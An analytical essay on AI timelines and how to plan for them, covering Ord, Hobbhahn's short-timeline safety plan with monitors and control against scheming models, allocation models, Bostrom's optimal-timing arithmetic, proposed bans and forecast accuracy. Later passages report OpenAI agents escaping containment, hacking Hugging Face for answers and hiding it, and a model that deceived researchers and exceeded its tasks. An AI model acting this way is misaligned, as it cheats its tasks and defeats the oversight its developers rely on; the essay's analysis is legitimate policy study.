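Yudkowsky and Soares's best answer is that a ban becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait. As methods improve, developers need fewer chips to build a dangerous system, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that stopping them may eventually be impossible. Governments that expect superintelligence in 2060 might therefore still have to act decades earlier. But they would then need to know how long a ban will remain enforceable, which is also a question about timing. Yudkowsky and Soares think inspectors could find every relevant data centre as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips. If better methods halved that number every year (a rate invented for illustration), it would fall to about 100 in ten years, and a hundred chips use no more electricity than a hundred American homes.

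## The view that plans should cover a range of dates

Some people accept that nobody can know when advanced AI will arrive but think the date matters anyway, because the work worth doing depends on it. A project that takes fifteen years won't help if advanced AI arrives in 2028, and a patch for today's models may be useless if it arrives in 2045. These people therefore want to divide effort among the possible dates instead of planning for only one.

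The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), warns governments against two mistakes. The first is to hear that experts disagree and then believe whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who is told that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts find that credible too. The second is to wait until the uncertainty clears. Ord expects it to last until the events are under way, when governments will have only blunt measures left. He gives an even chance that AI will transform the world by 2038, but a one in five chance that it will do so either within three years or more than a century from now.

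### Work for the next few years

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), of the safety laboratory Apollo Research, tried to write a safety plan for an imagined AI company that believes it will build AGI by 2027. The company would carry out any plan he proposed, as long as it caused no more than three months' delay. He assumed that two or three years would bring only better versions of existing safety tools, with no scientific breakthroughs in alignment and no major treaties.

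Hobbhahn set two minimum goals. The company must prevent thieves from stealing its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and prevent the model from copying them elsewhere itself. And the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not get away with scheming, or secretly working against its developers. If the company achieves both, it can have that AI work on making the next one safe. He hoped this could compress a century of human safety research into less than a year.

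His most urgent measures all adapt methods that already exist:

- Companies should keep models reasoning in writing that people can read, even if that doubles the cost of ordinary use.
- Automatic monitors should check the reasoning and the actions for signs of deception or attempts to gain power.
- Engineers should also design safeguards that work even if the model is scheming and its written reasoning hides it. The field calls this approach control.
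- Researchers should find out when and why models scheme, and build tests that show whether the monitors and safeguards would catch it.
- Companies should tighten physical and computer security, starting early because some of the measures take years to develop.

Hobbhahn still wanted fundamental research to continue, but gave it lower priority because working out the fundamentals first is too risky when time is short.

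Hobbhahn originally wrote that a plan without the urgent measures would very likely end in catastrophe. A reader of his post objected that readable reasoning and good monitoring might well be enough to stop the first such AI from scheming successfully, even without the other safeguards. Hobbhahn conceded the point and said he should have written that the risk would be higher than humanity ought to accept. The correction matters to anyone with a limited budget, because if each measure lowers the risk by some amount and none is indispensable, people can compare how much each one lowers it for the money.

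Another reader pointed out that the plan leaves out governments and sketched one that relies on them. Researchers would show officials what dangerous models can do, draft proposals for a national or international project, and work out how inspectors could verify that companies obey new rules. They would also help governments prepare for emergencies and decide in advance what the other companies should do if one pulls far ahead. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2024) gives a good reason to write such plans early. Governments will probably become alarmed at some point, and if no good plan exists by then, people without the relevant expertise will write one in a hurry.

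Jurkovic also suggested that anyone planning to spend a year in an ordinary job to gain credentials for a safety job should consider applying for the safety job now. Jurkovic advised people to do only what has to happen before AGI, because AGI can do the rest.

Jurkovic's *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) is the closest 2026 successor to Hobbhahn's plan, with an even shorter horizon. Jurkovic thinks there may be an even chance of superintelligence by early 2028 if nobody slows development, and looks for work that would produce results within six to twelve months. Jurkovic recommends that people without technical skills press the AI companies or the state of California for a pause or a much slower pace, and turn to the federal government if a serious enough incident occurs. To prepare for a pause, Jurkovic recommends that technical experts outside the companies measure how far AI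 has automated AI research and how companies divide their computing power. Hobbhahn assumed that no company would accept a long delay, but a delay is Jurkovic's main hope, as it is for Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues in *AI 2040* (2026).

Jurkovic complains that most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on things unlikely to produce results within a year. That may be a fair criticism of how effort is divided, but a median of early 2028 still leaves a 50% chance of later dates, and any slowdown Jurkovic's campaign achieves would raise that chance.

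### Work that takes longer

Much of the most valuable work would fail Jurkovic's test. Ord's examples include basic research, founding an organisation or a field of study, completing a doctorate, training students and rising through the ranks of government. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord did not know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments seek their advice.

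Ord hesitated over one such project, his book *The Precipice*, about threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now considers it one of the best things he has done, but after it came out he again thought there was no time to write another. He has since estimated that a book takes about five years to have real impact, and that the chance of transformative AI within five years is about one in five. The risk of being too late therefore removes only about a fifth of a new book's expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

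*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, compares what would be useful if AI fully automated its own research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. For 2027, Forethought favours detailed plans built on ready-to-use techniques. Outreach to school pupils and university students is much more useful for the later dates, because they would have time to become researchers. So is support for candidates for junior political office, who need years to reach senior office. A strong AI safety community in China would also take a long time to build, and would matter more later, because China would be more likely to have caught up with or overtaken the United States.

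If advanced AI arrives late, some present work will be obsolete by then. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote, and that by 2035 different companies may lead and different people will hold office. He advises anyone planning for a late arrival to rely less on methods tailored to today's models and to make fewer compromises to please today's leaders.

The categories overlap, since a team formed for an emergency in 2028 can turn to other problems if the emergency doesn't come. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* argued that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI comes early. That is plausible for tests and security, but less so for a campaign whose whole message is that disaster is a year away.

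### Reasons to act early or late

Twelve years earlier, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when an hour of work does the most to prevent human extinction or a comparable disaster. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the less clearly people can see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought this could easily reduce the value of specific research to less than a tenth of what it would be worth later.

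Against this he set three kinds of work that are worth more when people do them early:

- **Course-setting** means finding out whether a movement is heading in the right direction. A correction does more good the sooner it comes.
- **Self-improvement** means lasting gains in ability, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. Someone who makes these gains early has longer to use them.
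- **Growth** means using work now to produce more work later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought that an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours later.

He thought that a movement that recruits too quickly may lose its values or collapse, and that recruitment slows once the people most likely to join have joined.

Ord was less sure about a further reason to start early, which he called serial depth. Some research has to go through many stages in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, so hiring more people at the end won't make up for a late start. He could not say how many years of lead time this requires, but the business examples he knew of suggested a couple at most.

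He concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on course-setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks for later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, gives the subject academic standing or stops a movement from becoming too abstract to keep its members.

This advice depended on when human-level AI was expected. Ord cited a survey of experts whose median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, so he expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years away. He now gives 2038 as his even-chance date, only two years earlier than the 2040 estimate. But twelve years have passed, so the time remaining has roughly halved, and by his own reasoning the balance should have moved towards specific research. Nearsightedness is also a smaller problem when the threat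 is close. Jurkovic wrote in 2024 that one advantage of short timelines is that most of the pieces are already in place, which makes it easier to see what needs doing.

### Cotton-Barratt's model

Ord's argument treats the date as roughly known. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, considered what changes when the date is uncertain. He compared work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. He started from the premise that nobody knows how much work the safety problem will take, which might be a hundred researcher-years or a million. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, then each doubling of total effort adds about the same chance of success, whether it goes from 100 to 200 researcher-years or from 10,000 to 20,000. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of total effort, so one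 extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is the total work done by the time a solution is needed.

The value of an extra unit of work on either problem is then

value ∝ p × n / r,

where p is the probability of facing the problem and n measures how relevant today's work will turn out to be, which allows for Ord's nearsightedness. The person who works first gets no extra credit for solving the easy parts, because somebody else would have solved them later.

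Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival, and that work on late arrival would eventually total ten times as much as work on early arrival. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work would do about three times as much good if aimed at early arrival, even though early arrival was less likely.

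That calculation assumes that work done now has no effect on how much others do later. His second model instead assumes that the field grows in proportion to its size, so anyone who adds 1% to all the work done so far also makes the future total 1% larger. Under logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever the solution is needed, so only the probabilities and the amount of past work matter. His colleagues' median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one. Work on the early problem is therefore worth 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, times as much as work on the late one, which makes late work about 1.5 times as valuable.

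Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models, and took this as weak support for more work on early arrival. The support is indeed weak, because the ratio in the first model ranges from about 0.12, if every estimate takes its lowest value, to 153, if every one takes its highest. His conclusion that neither date clearly deserves all the effort is better supported.

The early period ends in 2035, and Ord's present median makes the two periods look much closer to equally likely than they did in 2015. If they were exactly equally likely and nothing else had changed, the first model would favour early work by a factor of 15 and the second by a factor of 3. But many more people now work on the early problem.

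### Dividing a budget

The same logarithmic model also applies to dividing a whole budget between dates. Suppose advanced AI may arrive early, in the middle or late, and that spending a share x of the budget on one of these dates yields p × v × ln(x), where p is the probability that AI arrives then and v is how much good the work does in that case. The best plan makes an extra pound equally useful on every date. The yield from an extra pound is proportional to p × v / x, so each date's share should be proportional to p × v.

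Suppose early, middle and late dates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and values of 1, 2 and 1. The middle date has the higher value because people have time to finish substantial work but can still see roughly what they are preparing for. Multiplying each probability by its value gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 1.3, so the best split of the money is about 38%, 46% and 15%. The middle date gets the most money even though the early date is more likely.

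The next table varies the probability of early arrival and keeps the ratio between the other two probabilities fixed. Its last column shows the harm from keeping the original 38–46–15 plan after the forecast changes, measured as the share of the budget that would have to be lost to do equal harm.

| Probability of early arrival | Early | Middle | Late | Cost of keeping the old plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
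| 0.3 | 21% | 59% | 20% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 46% | 15% | none |
| 0.6 | 48% | 39% | 13% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 21% | 7% | 20% |

If the probability of early arrival rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the ideal share of the budget for early arrival rises by ten percentage points, but a planner who ignores the change loses only the equivalent of 2% of the budget. Reorganising could easily cost more than that, although a rise to 0.8 is worth acting on.

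This partly supports the argument in *Enough about AI timelines*, an essay by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, that a strong plan should not depend on every small change in the forecasts. Jurkovic's median forecast, for example, was about the end of 2027 in December 2024, later moved further out, and was back at about the end of 2027 by November 2026. Anyone who had changed their career plans each time would have ended up with their original plan. But the argument does not cover large changes, or people whose work has a deadline.

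Sometimes even a large change in the forecast shouldn't change the plan. If nothing anyone does now could help with early arrival, work aimed at it has no value, and the budget splits 75% to 25% between the middle and late dates whether the probability of early arrival is 0.3 or 0.8. The forecast matters most when work aimed at different dates does similar amounts of good.

The formula overstates the case for diversifying because the logarithm of x falls without limit as x approaches zero, so any date with some probability and some value must get some money. In practice, 1% of a small budget may not pay for even one researcher. A single person also can't easily spend 38% of their time on emergency planning and 15% on theory. The shares make most sense for the field as a whole, and each newcomer should look for areas that get less than their share. If the field already spent 70% of its effort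 on early arrival, 20% on the middle date and 10% on the late one, an extra person would do about four times as much good working on the middle date as on early arrival.

### Extra weight on early arrival

The budget leaves out people who have not started yet, who can help prepare for a late date but not for an early one. Suppose they will add an amount equal to half of today's budget for the middle date and an amount equal to all of it for the late date. With the original probabilities, it is then best to spend 68% of today's budget on early arrival, 32% on the middle date and nothing on the late one. This is the strongest reason to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify.

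It applies less to work that grows. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and many of the people for AI safety, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by between two and six from 2027 to 2035, so recruiting one person or investing one pound today could yield several by then.

Even so, a model of spending over time also supported spending quickly. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, compares the best schedule with a low, constant rate of spending. If the safety problem is moderately hard, the best schedule does 39% better when the median date for AGI is 2030, but only 12% better when it is 2050. Schedules that do well across many possible worlds also spend faster. The model handles research by outsiders poorly, a weakness its makers admit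 matters most for late AGI dates.

If AGI arrives early, it may be too late to change the outcome. A commenter on Jurkovic's 2024 post asked whether the outcome must already be settled if AGI is so close, or whether anyone could change the odds by more than 0.1%, which the commenter called meaningless. Jurkovic replied that a near date may make progress harder, but that each additional person is then a larger part of the total effort. Even a change of 0.1 percentage points would matter, since reducing the risk of extinction by that much would save 8 million lives in expectation.

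Forethought also objects that averting an AI takeover is worth less if the world that survives turns out badly. Its authors think that if advanced AI arrives very early and suddenly, a handful of people are more likely to seize power. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* roughly estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 1.29 or 1.54 times as valuable if AI automates its own research in 2035 instead of 2027. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. The authors think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well achieve that larger cut in the 2027 case. They advise funders to aim nearer 2035, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. Several of the underlying numbers are, in one author's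 words, "illegible guesses", but the reason for treating people and money differently doesn't depend on them.

Planning around an early date can also do lasting harm if the date is wrong. Cotton-Barratt noted that if AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, preparing for it will look foolish afterwards in most of the 99% of cases where it doesn't, even if it was a sensible precaution. He thought fear of looking foolish kept too many people away from early scenarios. But he also worried that a large movement that seemed sure of an early date would find it harder to get attention for a later one. Ord expects some of this to happen in 2027, because many people heard of the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, though its authors meant it as an illustration. People who gave up a doctorate or a promising government career because they expected AI early would also find it hard to make up the lost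 years.

Ord's advice therefore depends on his audience. He thinks governments, universities and civil society should do more to prepare for an early arrival. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may now be betting on an early arrival rather than hedging against it, though he admits he can't see all their work.

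## The view that the date is something to choose

Governments can slow AI development and companies can hold models back, so the date advanced AI arrives is partly a choice. Some people therefore ask which date would be best and who could bring it about. Ord and Cotton-Barratt ask instead how to prepare for a date that other people's decisions will determine.

### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) began by estimating how many potential lives are lost through delay. He supposed that a very advanced civilisation could settle other stars and use their energy to run simulated human lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumed that each star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating one brain takes 10¹⁷, five times Hotz's figure. The supercluster could then support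 10³⁸ lives at a time, and each second of delay would mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives. If only biological people are possible, with ten billion around each star, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, though these numbers seem to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years. Even if their resources lasted only one billion, a delay of ten million years would waste 1% of them, while extinction would waste them all. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of at least ten million years. Bostrom advised utilitarians to minimise existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

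The argument depends on several ethical premises. Failing to create a happy person must count as a loss, and the value of lives must add up, so that a trillion good lives are worth far more than a billion. People must also be willing to maximise expected value even when the stakes are this large and the probabilities this speculative. It must also matter little when a life is lived. Bostrom thought his view of the stakes could still hold with some discounting of the future, but the figure of ten million years holds only with very little. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, each year of delay reduces the value of everything that follows by about 1%, so lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of roughly one year.

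Even if all these premises hold, the argument does not support a permanent ban. A thousand-year delay would use up a millionth of a billion-year future. But if people can never settle the stars without advanced AI, a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

He also considered a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. For this person, those now alive have to survive long enough to benefit from humanity's flourishing, so speed matters too, and the risk of dying of old age has to be weighed against the risk of a catastrophe. Bostrom did not attempt that calculation in 2003.

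### The interests of people now alive

Bostrom attempted it 23 years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom answers that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

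Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which means a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. The threshold is this high mainly because of the assumed cure for ageing. If superintelligence raised the 40 years only to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

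The next model allows people to wait while safety research lowers the risk. It has four quantities: the yearly death rate before launch, m₀, which Bostrom sets at 1/40; the death rate after a successful launch, m₁, which is 1/1,400; the initial risk of catastrophe, p₀; and the rate r at which that risk declines. The wait that gives present people the most expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

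If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
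| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense mainly when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves quickly, the work is soon done, and if it hardly improves, waiting gains little unless the risk is very high.

The formula also gives the risk that remains when the wait ends, which is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r) whatever the initial risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still 19%. Few governments would approve a launch at that risk, and most people who object to it probably care about something the model leaves out, such as their descendants.

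Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the best wait. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months. If people also discount the future at 3% a year, distant centuries of life count for less and the best wait grows to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it is best to launch at once. If people are also reluctant to gamble the years they already have, the best wait is 1.1 years.

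The death rate makes a larger difference, and Bostrom's choice is hard to defend. A rate of 1/40 a year gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over people's lives, when most come in old age. In a world of 8 billion people, it implies nearly 200 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. At 0.8%, his formula gives a best wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but even at 1% the wait would be about nine years.

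### What a year of delay has to achieve

The main trade-off needs only simple arithmetic. If advanced AI would prevent every death, a year's delay costs the lives of about 0.8% of the people now living. For them, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points. (More exactly, the 0.8 should be multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well, because a failed launch saves nobody. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, the threshold is 0.64.)

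AI might prevent only some of these deaths, and most people give some weight to those not yet born. Both lower the threshold. In this table, the weight on future people is the value of all future lives as a multiple of the value of all present ones:

| Weight on future people | AI prevents all deaths | Half | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 points | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Equal to present people | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
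| Nine times present people | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.008 |

As more weight is given to future people, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay shrinks toward the threshold in *Astronomical Waste*, where almost any reduction is enough.

The calculation counts every death equally, which fits Bostrom's assumption that everyone saved would have the same 1,400 years ahead of them. Suppose instead that AI gave each person only ten extra years. With a year's delay, 0.8% of people would lose ten years each, while in a catastrophe everyone would lose about fifty. The threshold would drop from 0.8 to 0.16 percentage points, even if we gave no weight to future people.

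Whether a year of delay can meet these thresholds depends on how much risk there is to remove. If the risk is 20% and a year of delay cuts it by a tenth, the gain is two percentage points, well above every threshold in the table. If the risk is 5%, the same proportional cut gains half a point, which is too little if AI would prevent all deaths but enough if it would prevent half. If catastrophe is nearly certain, as Yudkowsky believes, delay gives up almost nothing, because the launch would probably have saved nobody.

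The threshold also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a tenth of the average chance of dying this year, and so should be more willing to wait. Bostrom infers that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off should aim for an earlier date. He rejects the view that someone who has reached seventy has already had a full life, which would favour waiting for the sake of the young. One of his reasons is a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

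The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis alone supports no particular policy, and that he left the interests of future generations for later work. A reply in the discussion of the paper defends studying present people's interests separately, as one part of a fuller ethics. That is reasonable, but nobody should choose a launch date from that part alone, because even people who never think about the distant future usually want their children to outlive them and the world not to end.

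### Early or late pauses

Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good after developers have built advanced AI but before they release it widely. Researchers could then test the system itself, rather than only weaker ones, and use it to speed up their work. He supposes that the risk would then fall at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for another year, 5% or 10% for the next five years, and 2% from then on.

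Suppose advanced AI is five years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until the AI arrives. The best pause after its arrival lasts 1.3 years, long enough to get the fast gains. If people could also shorten the five years, they would do best to build the system immediately, study it for 1.3 years and launch it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have arrived. Bostrom's motto for this approach is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

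The conclusion depends on where he placed the fast gains. He also assumed that catastrophe can happen only at launch, so that an unreleased system is harmless while people study it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI firm Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Those agents were far from superintelligent, but if laboratories cannot reliably contain them, hurrying to the stage where people study a much more capable system is a worse idea than it appears in the model.

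In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it repeatedly. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system passes and wait if it fails. If advanced AI is five years away and safety improves by 10% a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

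### Who can delay it

OpenAI did act on its tests in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed that it cancelled the release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

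This was a real sacrifice for a company in a race, but a short one. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026) that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Withholding a model protects the public from that model but does little to postpone advanced AI if the company keeps developing the next one.

Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because this requires no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the leaders are only a few months ahead. That would cover the four months in which he expects safety progress to be fastest, and little of the year that follows.

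Governments could impose a longer delay. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban therefore covers what most people in the field would call advanced AI. The bill would also pause work on the most capable systems until a new federal department has written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

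The bill also prohibits systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the ban would apply to AI that the leading laboratories are already developing, because the sponsors themselves say current models can automate research. If so, the bill would require companies to withdraw existing systems as well as postpone future ones. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

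The full bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). A British bill against superintelligence is also unlikely to become law, because Parliament gives little time to private members' bills like it, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

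A permanent ban is also hard to justify by either of Bostrom's arguments. In his simplest model, a ban is best for present people only if the risk exceeds 97%, or 33% if AI would add just twenty years of life. A utilitarian who cares about the distant future would accept a very long delay but not an endless one. The better defence is that a later Congress can repeal a ban, whereas extinction is irreversible. Bostrom worries that repeal would never come, because each generation of leaders might be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades.

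Governments could also limit hardware. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes chip monitoring similar to Yudkowsky and Soares's, with restrictions that would last until people can develop superintelligence safely. Temporary restrictions like these fit the case for delay better than a permanent ban does. The paper concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

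### If rivals continue

A delay can make the outcome worse if a more careless developer launches first. Suppose a leading company could launch now with a 20% risk of catastrophe, or wait a year and reduce the risk to 18%. If it waits, there is a 25% chance that a rival launches first, with a risk of 30%. The overall risk of waiting is then 0.75 × 18% + 0.25 × 30% = 21%, slightly higher than the 20% risk of launching now. With these invented figures, waiting lowers the risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below one in six.

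National laws have the same weakness. Bostrom warns that a pause might move the work to less cooperative states or into secret programmes. If the law exempted national security, the work might move to the armed forces, where there would be less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses.

Supporters of a delay can reply that this is a reason to bind the rivals too. The Sanders and Casar bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. Bostrom sketches a modest version, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. Each country would have to believe that the other had no large hidden centre, but would not have to trust its intentions. Bostrom also warns that a strict worldwide ban could more easily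 become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere, and that the apparatus enforcing it might grow oppressive.

### If hardware accumulates

Chip factories could keep producing chips during a pause on AI development. When the pause ended, developers could use all the accumulated chips at once. Researchers call this a hardware overhang.

Suppose the computing power available to a leading developer doubles every year. After a five-year pause, the developer would have 32 times as much. Without the pause, it would have built several intermediate models in that time, and people could have learned from their faults. After the pause, its first new model might use all the added computing power at once, and advanced AI might arrive only a year or two later than it would have otherwise. Bostrom notes that in an extreme case, the pause might last until people could run a dangerous system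 on consumer hardware, where no government could control it.

The jump would probably be smaller than 32-fold. Companies buy AI chips because they expect to profit from more capable models, and a long pause would give them less reason to keep buying. Governments could also limit chips during the pause, as the data centre bill would. Or they could end the pause in stages, letting developers double their computing power once a year. Developers would then build the intermediate models, and the pause would still delay AI by the full five years. Ending the pause in stages would require an authority that outlasts the pause and can resist pressure from companies with idle chips and impatient investors.

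Better methods also accumulate, and inspectors cannot count them as they can count chips. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a frozen stock of chips could do what would have taken 32 times as many chips at the start. Yudkowsky and Soares propose banning the research as well, but that ban would be much harder to enforce than one on data centres.

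## Whether the date can be forecast well enough to act on

The four views differ first on how much anyone can know about the date. Hotz ruled out superintelligence for ten years, while Yudkowsky has held since his fire alarm essay that nobody will get a usable date. People who spread their effort over several dates need only rough probabilities, but a government deciding how long to delay AI needs some idea of when it would otherwise arrive. Enough forecast dates have now passed to check how wrong the forecasts were and in which direction.

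### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026. The forecasts came from superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), the general public, AI experts, the heads of AI companies, and Todd himself. He made his own formal forecasts as a member of LEAP, a panel that regularly answers questions about AI, which he joined in August 2025.

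Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks anyone who read their predictions of six months as six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
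| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. The length of a software task is the time a human expert would need to complete it. Annualised revenue is the current rate of income scaled up to a year.

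The forecasts' errors differ considerably in size. Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it came close to that score more than three years early. The superforecasters' revenue forecast was only about five months late. Todd's own revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

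Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, and the fast one continued. He also misread how test scores rise. Scores tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

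Todd's record is less damning than a list of misses suggests, because most of the forecasts that were too low depended on the same guess about the trend. They are closer to one error than to five. He chose the questions and graded his own answers. The outcomes fell within his stated range for three of his five formal forecasts and far above it for the other two.

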